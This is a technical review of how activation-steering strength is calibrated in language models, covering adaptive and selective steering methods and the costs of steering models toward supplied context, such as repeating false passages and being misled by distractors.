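Equal nominal strengths are a poor basis for comparing methods. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, instead set every method to the same average coherence and compared how strongly each produced the target trait. They find the strength by binary search:

1. Start with a range of strengths from 0 to 10.
2. Generate responses at the midpoint and average their coherence scores, which a judge model gives on a scale from 0 to 100.
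3. If the average is above the target, make the midpoint the new lower end of the range. Otherwise, make it the new upper end.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, or until the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes about ten halvings.
5. Take the two tested settings whose coherence is just above and just below the target, and interpolate between their trait scores.

For example, suppose the target coherence is 80 and strengths of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 1.875 give coherence scores of 30, 70, 92 and 84. If the search stopped there, the two settings nearest the target would be those with coherence scores of 84 and 70. If their trait scores were 60 and 74, the estimated trait score at a coherence of 80 would be 64. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as strength increases. If coherence dips and then recovers, the search may select the wrong strength.

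Heyman and Vandeputte used this search to test a method that varies the strength by token. They had compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly, such as those at sentence boundaries, and others hardly at all. Their method imitates this pattern:

h' = h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

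Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match those the instruction would produce. The table gives trait scores out of 100, averaged over evil, flattery and hallucination, at a coherence of 80 and at the coherence that prompting reached.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence of 80 | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence of prompting | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence of 80 | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence of prompting |
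|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector with fixed strength, one layer | 87.9 | 51.1 | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 99.1 | 76.5 | 87.2 | 61.5 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token improved the trait score in every one-layer comparison with the trained fixed-strength vector. In Qwen, the first two methods were almost level when the target coherence was 80 but 16 points apart when the target was the coherence of prompting, so a comparison at one target may not hold at another.

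An average of 80 also allows many broken responses, because a fifth of them could score zero if the rest were perfect. For context steering, a better target would be a fixed share of broken outputs, such as 1%. Tuning each vector's strength to that target could show whether the combined ContextFocus vector has a better direction than its two parts or is merely longer.

### In-Distribution Steering

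A fixed strength does not adjust for where an activation starts. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a token's probability peaks differs between prompts, and they see this as a reason to adapt the strength to each prompt. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for each token by applying the out-of-range hypothesis directly. The method uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the normal range for the target behaviour.

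To find that range, they record activations at the last token of prompts where the model already shows the behaviour, and keep only the few directions that account for 40% of the variation. They then measure each activation's Mahalanobis distance from the average, which gives more weight to differences in directions where activations vary little. The boundary ε is the distance within which 95% of the recorded activations fall.

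The steered activation h + αv reaches the boundary where its squared distance from the average equals ε². This is a quadratic equation in α, with coefficients a, b and c that depend on h, v and the recorded activations. The method uses the larger solution:

α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

If the line along v never enters the region, the equation has no solution. The method then uses α = −b / 2a, which brings the activation as close to the region as possible.

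Suppose the normal region is a circle of radius 2 around (0, 0), and v is (1, 0). An activation at (−5, 1) enters the circle at a strength of 3.27 and leaves it at 6.73, so the method uses 6.73. Whenever the path crosses the region, the method pushes the activation to the far edge rather than the centre. An activation at (−5, 3) passes above the circle, so the method uses 5, the strength that brings it closest.

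Vogels and colleagues tested open-ended responses from six models on hallucination, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. Their score is the share of unaligned responses that steering corrects, and it is negative if steering makes matters worse. It averaged about 0.55 for their method, compared with 0.32 for a fixed strength of 1 and 0.27 for 1.5. Their method's average perplexity was slightly higher, at 4.7, compared with 4.3 and 4.6 for the two fixed strengths.

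The adaptive method's gain was uneven. On refusal, it scored 0.86, while a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.84 with lower perplexity. The adaptive method also steered more strongly overall. In Gemma-2-2B, its average strength across layers and tokens was 1.5 to 4 times that of the fixed setting. Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger steering rather than better placement, and a search at equal perplexity could separate the two effects.

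An adaptive rule can also do more damage than a fixed strength. Vogels and colleagues tested an earlier method, MERA, which pushes each activation up to a set position along the steering vector. They calibrated that position on a spam-filtering task and used it throughout. On refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 27.5 with MERA and 5.0 with a fixed strength of 1. In-Distribution Steering has a related weakness, because it takes its normal range from the last token of the prompt and applies it to generated tokens, whose activations may differ.

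### Steering to a target projection or its mirror image

Herbster and colleagues steer only the tokens that seem to need it. They train a classifier to separate the activations of honest and dishonest responses, which gives a boundary m along the steering direction. A token at position ρ stays unchanged if ρ is at or above m. Below the boundary, they compare two rules:

- **Target projection:** move the token to μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for honest responses.
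- **Mirror image:** add 2α(m − ρ). At α = 1, the token ends as far above the boundary as it was below it.

Suppose the boundary is at 0, dishonest responses average −5, and honest ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Uniform steering at a strength of 1 adds 10, the difference between the two averages, to every token.

| Token's starting position | Uniform, strength 1 | Target projection, α = 2 | Mirror image, α = 1 |
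|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| −1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

Uniform steering moves the third token furthest from the honest average, although it needed no correction.

The selective rules did not consistently produce more of the target behaviour than uniform steering. In Llama-3.3-70B, a prompt telling the model to be dishonest lowered the honesty score to 24. Uniform steering raised it to 75, the target rule to 77 and the mirror rule to 62, all with coherence between 87 and 89. In Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering scored highest on honesty, with 80 compared with 66 and 54 for the selective rules, but the selective rules scored higher on compassion.

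The mirror rule had smaller side effects than uniform steering. In the compassion conversations, repetition rose to 18% under uniform steering but stayed stable under the mirror rule. Llama scored 82.2% on the MMLU exam without steering. Uniform steering toward honesty lowered the score by about 13 points, and the mirror rule lowered it by 3. The target rule lowered it by 16, because many tokens in ordinary exam questions fell below the honesty boundary and received a full correction they did not need. Selective steering therefore depends on a well-placed boundary. Neither selective rule measurably slowed generation.

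For context steering, such a rule could in principle steer only the first token of "Brian Niccol", which might prevent the name from being cut off at "Brian Nic". Whether a boundary can separate the first token from the rest is unknown.

### Steering a random share of tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues reduce the number of steered tokens by chance. At every token, their method adds the vector with probability p and otherwise does nothing:

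h' = h + mαv, where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

To set the strength α, they steer every token and look for the value just below the point where perplexity and repetition rise sharply, much as in the two-step rule. They then keep that strength for every value of the Bernoulli parameter p. They chose 2 to 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma-2-2B, although both vectors had length 1.

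In Llama, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language. Steering toward fear or sadness required more tokens, and steering 70% of them gave over 75% of the full effect. The share of steered tokens mattered more in Gemma, where cutting it from 90% to 50% kept nine-tenths of the effect on toxicity but less than half of the effect on fear. Perplexity and repetition fell as fewer tokens were steered, at least in the toxicity test on Gemma, where both were reported.

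The best strength rose as p fell, so an operator can partly make up for fewer pushes by making each one stronger. The method therefore adds p as a second setting to tune alongside the strength.

Three guards against broken text accompany the method. One is the repetition penalty, and the other two change the steered activation:

- **Length:** after steering, rescale the activation to its original length.
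- **Clamp:** keep the activation's position along v between 0 and 40.

In the Gemma test where the three guards together reduced repetition, they also cut perplexity from about 82 to 30. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the guards did not weaken the steering, but two of the guards alter the steered activation, and the researchers did not report the behavioural effect with the guards off or test each guard separately.

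Rescaling a steered activation to its original length also shrinks the components that steering didn't change. This matters for context steering because those components might carry information from the passage. For example, if steering adds (6, 0) to an activation of (6, 8), the result is (12, 8), which rescaling reduces to about (8.3, 5.5). The length is 10 again, but the second number has shrunk by almost a third. At a very large strength, it would shrink nearly to zero.

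Random steering also suits long text better than short answers. Eshraghi and colleagues generated up to 128 tokens, so at p = 0.5 about 64 of them received the vector. The choice between "Kevin" and "Brian" depends on a single token, which would not receive the vector half of the time.

### Repairing activations with a generative model

Another approach is to steer strongly and then correct the result. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from ordinary web text. The model learned to turn random noise into realistic activations, just as image diffusion models turn noise into realistic images.

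One procedure repairs a steered activation by mixing it in equal parts with random noise and using a diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 small steps. The result should lie close to natural activations while keeping the intended change. More noise allows larger corrections but also erases more of the information in the steered activation.

The repair was tested on sentiment, personas and 500 sparse autoencoder features. At the same level of fluency, repaired activations produced more of the target concept. For example, when the model was steered toward text about scientific testing methods, the unrepaired output repeated "the determination of the method for", while the repaired output was a readable sentence about official testing methods. For an evil persona, a strength of 3 with repair had the same fluency score as a strength of 2 without it, although that score was only 34 out of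 100.

These results give the out-of-range hypothesis some support, since moving activations back toward the natural range made the text more fluent. Luo and colleagues also compared whole trade-off curves, which is more informative than a comparison at a single strength.

Repair takes a lot of computation. The diffusion model for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it for 20 steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model needs for one token. The repair model is also specific to a layer, and the main one for this Llama covers layer 15, while ContextFocus steers layer 13. It processes each activation separately, without access to the passage, so it can make an activation plausible without preserving the right answer.

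### Evidence on knowledge conflicts

None of the adaptive methods described so far has results on knowledge conflicts, but two earlier methods do: SpARE, by Zhao and colleagues, and the method of Minder and colleagues, which the table lists as setting a value.

| Method | What adapts | What an operator still has to tune | Tested on knowledge conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, two-step rule | Nothing | Strength and limits on damage | The ContextFocus sweep provides suitable data |
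| Token-specific strength | Strength at each token | Overall strength and training examples | No |
| In-Distribution Steering | Strength at each token and layer | Boundary, share of variation kept, choice of layers | No |
| Target projection and mirror image | Which tokens to steer, and how far | Strength, layer and boundary | No |
| Bernoulli sparse steering | Which tokens to steer, at random | Strength, share of tokens and guards | No |
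| Generative repair | The correction after steering | Strength, amount of noise and a trained repair model | No |
| SpARE | Size of the edit, up to usual feature values | Strength, layers and features | Yes |
| Setting a value | Size of the edit, to reach the chosen value | The value and the layer | Yes |

SpARE did poorly with Llama-3.1-8B on FaithEval when its settings came from other test sets, which suggests that adapting to each prompt does not make a setting safe on new data. A fair test of the newer methods would compare them with a fixed strength on questions not used for tuning, with both producing the same share of broken outputs.

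## What a fluent setting can still cost

A steering strength that keeps the text readable can still lead to wrong answers. A model steered toward the context can fluently repeat a false passage from it, and tests for loops, truncation and incoherence would miss the error because they only measure readability.

Lou and colleagues give examples from RGB, the set of questions whose passages support false answers. Without steering, a model answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election. With steering, it answered Donald Trump, the false answer in its passages. Steering also changed the answer for GPT-3's release date from June 2020 to June 2010. The benchmark counts both changes as improvements because it measures only whether the model follows the passages.

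Farahani and colleagues also used false passages, so whenever steering successfully made the model copy from the passage, its answer was factually wrong, even though perplexity hardly rose at a strength of −3.

### How the best strength depends on the passages

Whether steering toward the context makes answers more accurate depends on how often the passages are right. Suppose that a share t of the passages that contradict a model's memory are right, and that the memorised answer is right in all other cases. The share of correct answers is then:

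correct = t × p_s + (1 − t) × p_o

The table applies this formula to the answer rates from the ContextFocus sweep, assuming the model would respond to true corrections as it did to the sweep's false ones.

| Contradicting passages that are right | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35.5% | 56.0% | 64.5% | 52.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 39.0% | 39.2% | 31.6% |
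| 20% | 31.5% | 26.2% | 20.2% | 16.2% |

A strength of 2 gives the most correct answers if more than about 49% of the contradicting passages are right. Between 34% and 49%, a strength of 1 is better, and below 34% it is better not to steer. If only 20% are right, a strength of 2 lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points, although only 0.2% of outputs loop.

### Questions without a conflict

Steering also affects how a model answers questions when the context doesn't conflict with its memory. Lou and colleagues tested this without a conflicting passage, on questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly, with the same fixed settings as in their tests on other datasets.

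| Test set | Correct when steered toward context | Correct when steered toward memory |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 85.5% | 98.0% |
| MacNoise | 86.7% | 80.8% |
| MemoTrap | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| CounterFact | 91.7% | 88.8% |

Steering toward the context therefore lost between 8.3% and 14.5% of the correct answers. But steering toward memory lost more on three of the four sets, although it should favour the memorised answer. So weaker reliance on memory can't explain the whole loss, and some of it is probably general damage from changing the activation. If these rates leave out invalid outputs, as the team's rates at different strengths seem to, the true losses are larger.

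Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on questions where the model already followed the passage and there was no conflict. Unsteered models answered at least 99% of them correctly. Steering with the team's small sets of sparse autoencoder features kept accuracy between 95.0% and 99.2% across three models and two test sets. SpARE, which steers many more features, lowered it to between 76.8% and 95.3%.

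A stronger effect on conflict questions can come with a smaller side effect. For Gemma-2-9B on NQ-Swap, the smaller set of features switched more answers to the one in the context than SpARE did, yet it kept 99.2% accuracy on questions without a conflict, compared with 76.8% for SpARE. The choice of vector can therefore matter as much as the strength.

The damage also depends on the task. Steering only the last prompt token hardly changed scores on the multiple-choice MMLU exam, but it lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require several steps. Gemma solved 62.6% of these problems without steering, 61.0% with the features that Zhang and colleagues chose on MacNoise, and 53.0% with the corresponding SpARE settings. Across all three models, their method lowered GSM8K scores by between 1 and 5 points. GSM8K scores may fall more than MMLU scores because an error in any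 step can spoil the result.

### Passages about something else

The most direct test of misleading context comes from Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* They use "specificity" for how well steering changes only the intended behaviour, and divide it into three kinds:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity:** the model keeps a closely related ability, in this case answering from memory when the prompt contains no passage.
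- **Robust specificity:** the model keeps that ability when the prompt contains a distracting passage.

They steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters toward the context, using vectors built from 256 NQ-Swap questions. To test robustness, they wrote distractors that share the question's topic but don't answer it. For example, one question asks who won the NCAA basketball championship in 1994 (the Arkansas Razorbacks), and the distractor states that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996.

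They compared five ways of finding a steering direction:

- **Difference of means:** the usual method, here contrasting wanted and unwanted answers.
- **Linear probe:** train a classifier to separate the two kinds of activation and use its weights.
- **Supervised vector:** train a vector to make the wanted answers more likely.
- **ReFT-r1:** train a vector for both of these goals at once.
- **Partial orthogonalisation:** reduce the overlap between the target direction and a direction for the behaviour to preserve, then remove what is left from the activation instead of adding a vector.

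Goyal and Daumé also trained the first four methods on questions without passages, paired with the original answers, to protect the models' use of memory. The table shows the results for the difference of means, calculated from the published baselines and changes.

| Model | Context answer after an altered passage | Correct answer with no passage | Correct answer after a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
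| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

Steering increased the share of answers that followed the context in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 8 to 27 points. The change in accuracy without a passage ranged from −7 to +5 points. Goyal and Daumé describe this accuracy as largely preserved, although the largest drop, for the supervised vector in Llama-3.2-3B, reduced the model's correct answers by more than a fifth.

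These small changes are consistent with the larger losses Lou and colleagues found. Their test included only questions the model had already answered correctly, so steering could lower the score but not raise it. Goyal and Daumé also included questions the model had got wrong, so new correct answers could offset lost ones. If Llama-3.1-8B answered 49% of the questions correctly without steering, and steering made it miss a tenth of those, accuracy would fall by about 5 points before counting any new correct answers.

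Most methods also preserved general abilities. The clearest exception was the supervised vector in Llama-3.1-8B. It lowered accuracy by 27 points on MMLU and 17 points on GSM8K, and roughly doubled perplexity on ordinary requests. Steering can also make a model less fluent without lowering its benchmark scores. In Qwen, ReFT-r1 raised perplexity from 3.8 to 14.8, but MMLU accuracy rose by 1 point.

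After a distractor, accuracy fell in all 20 combinations, by 10 to 25 points. With the difference of means, the three smaller models gave almost no correct answers. Partial orthogonalisation, which is designed to preserve a related behaviour, still lost 10 to 22 points. Goyal and Daumé similarly found that steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests also made them easier to trick into answering harmful ones.

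The choice of training examples may explain the result. Goyal and Daumé built their vectors from passages that answered the question and, as a safeguard, questions with no passage. None of the examples paired a question with an irrelevant passage, so the vectors could make the model favour whatever the passage contains, relevant or not. Adding irrelevant passages to the training examples would test this explanation.

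The loss may also overstate how often the models were misled. The test counts only exact matches with the true answer, so "the passage does not give the 1994 winner" scores zero, just as "the Kentucky Wildcats" does. The first reply would be correct for an assistant that should answer only from supplied documents. Counting distractor answers separately from replies that the passage lacks the answer would show how much of the loss is harmful.

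### The case for following the supplied text

Many researchers assume that a model should follow the supplied text by default. Zhang and colleagues write explicitly that "the retrieved evidence should be followed". The case for this default is strongest when an operator checks the documents and the model's memory is out of date, as in the Starbucks example. An operator can correct a document in minutes, but a wrong fact in a model's parameters is harder to find and change.

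A model that overrides a document without telling the user can also do harm. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes some overrides to alignment training, which shapes a model's values and conduct. The paper compared a model's activations on two versions of the same document, one confirming and one opposing a position on topics such as social bias, health and science. Steering along the resulting direction raised faithfulness to the document from 76% to 93% on 100 test cases.

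Lou and colleagues provide broader evidence in favour of steering. They applied the vector and strength chosen on NQ-Swap to retrieval, conversation and instruction tasks without further tuning. The table shows scores before and after steering.

| Task | What the prompt supplies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Passages with a false answer | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
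| CRAG | Web search results | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | An earlier conversation | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | Several earlier conversations | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval | Rules for the response | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |

Every score rose, but the RGB gains do not show that steering makes answers more accurate. Llama's gain of 20 points means it gave the false answer to 20 more questions out of 100. Outside a benchmark, following the passages more often would help only if they were true.

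CRAG is closer to ordinary use, because its search results can be long, outdated or only partly relevant. Steering raised scores there by 1.1 to 2.5 points. With 500 questions and scores near 25%, the standard error of each score is about 1.9 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance, though all four models improved. Llama gained 2.1 points with the steering vector and 1.0 with a control vector built from a random split of the data. The gains may be small because steering helps with useful passages and hurts with irrelevant ones.

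The conversation tasks give the best support for steering toward the prompt. A model cannot have memorised what a particular user told it earlier, so the prompt is the only source of the answer. In one example, a user asks for advice after mentioning an identity theft, and only the steered reply refers to the theft. Qwen gained 17.2 points on LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a model makes connections like this, but most of the other gains on the two conversation tasks were between 1 and 4 points.

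Using trusted documents does not solve the distractor problem. The statement about Kentucky's 1996 title is true, but it answers a different question. An operator therefore needs both accurate documents and a retrieval system that finds relevant passages.

The difference-of-means results give a rough estimate of how many passages need to be relevant for steering to help. For Llama-3.1-8B, steering gained 17 points with altered passages and lost 21 with distractors. If the altered passages had been true corrections, steering would have raised overall accuracy as long as distractors made up less than 17 / (17 + 21), or 45%, of the two kinds combined. For the other three models, the limit is between 36% and 54%. The estimate leaves out false passages, which would lower these limits.

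### Models that already follow the passage

Some newer models need little steering toward the context. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence false document followed by a question from PopQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the document's answer 97.6% to 99.1% of the time without steering. The study describes such models as correctable but vulnerable to fluent misinformation.

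Changing the instruction was enough to reverse which source these three models followed. On 100 questions, they followed the false document essentially every time when told to use only the document, but only 6% to 12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The second instruction worked less well on two open models. DeepSeek V3 still followed the document 71% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51% of the time. Each document was a single confident sentence, so the rates may differ for longer or less certain passages.

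Other methods try to choose which source to use for each question. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the passage matches the question, whether the passage agrees with the model's memory, and whether the model could answer without it. It feeds these three signals to the model through a small trained addition to the prompt. Across seven benchmarks, this reduced by 29.3 points the rate at which misleading context overrode the model's answer. The first signal directly addresses the distractor problem, since a passage about 1996 should be a poor match for a question about 1994.

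*SPARK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to set how much each layer's stored knowledge contributes to the answer. In its tests, this made answers more faithful and preserved general abilities, but the paper leaves noisier, real-world retrieval to future work.

### Costs at one strength or several

The studies of context steering report these side effects only at the chosen settings. Lou and colleagues published results at several neighbouring strengths for questions with a conflict, but not for those without one. Zhang and colleagues used side effects to choose a strength, and sometimes rejected the most effective one because of them, but published them only for their final settings.

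Goyal and Daumé searched strengths from 0.5 to 4, although their list of chosen values also includes 5. They chose each strength to balance the target behaviour against the related ability they wanted to preserve, which for context steering was answering without a passage. They did not consider distractors when choosing. A lower strength might have kept most of the gain on altered passages and lost fewer answers to distractors.

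*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) steered a different behaviour, how much a model's moral judgements depend on the details of a situation, and measured MMLU accuracy at eleven strengths. Accuracy declined as steering grew stronger in either direction, but by only 1 to 3 points in total. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, MMLU scores also changed little under most methods while accuracy after a distractor collapsed, so a flat MMLU curve is weak evidence that a strength is safe for context steering.
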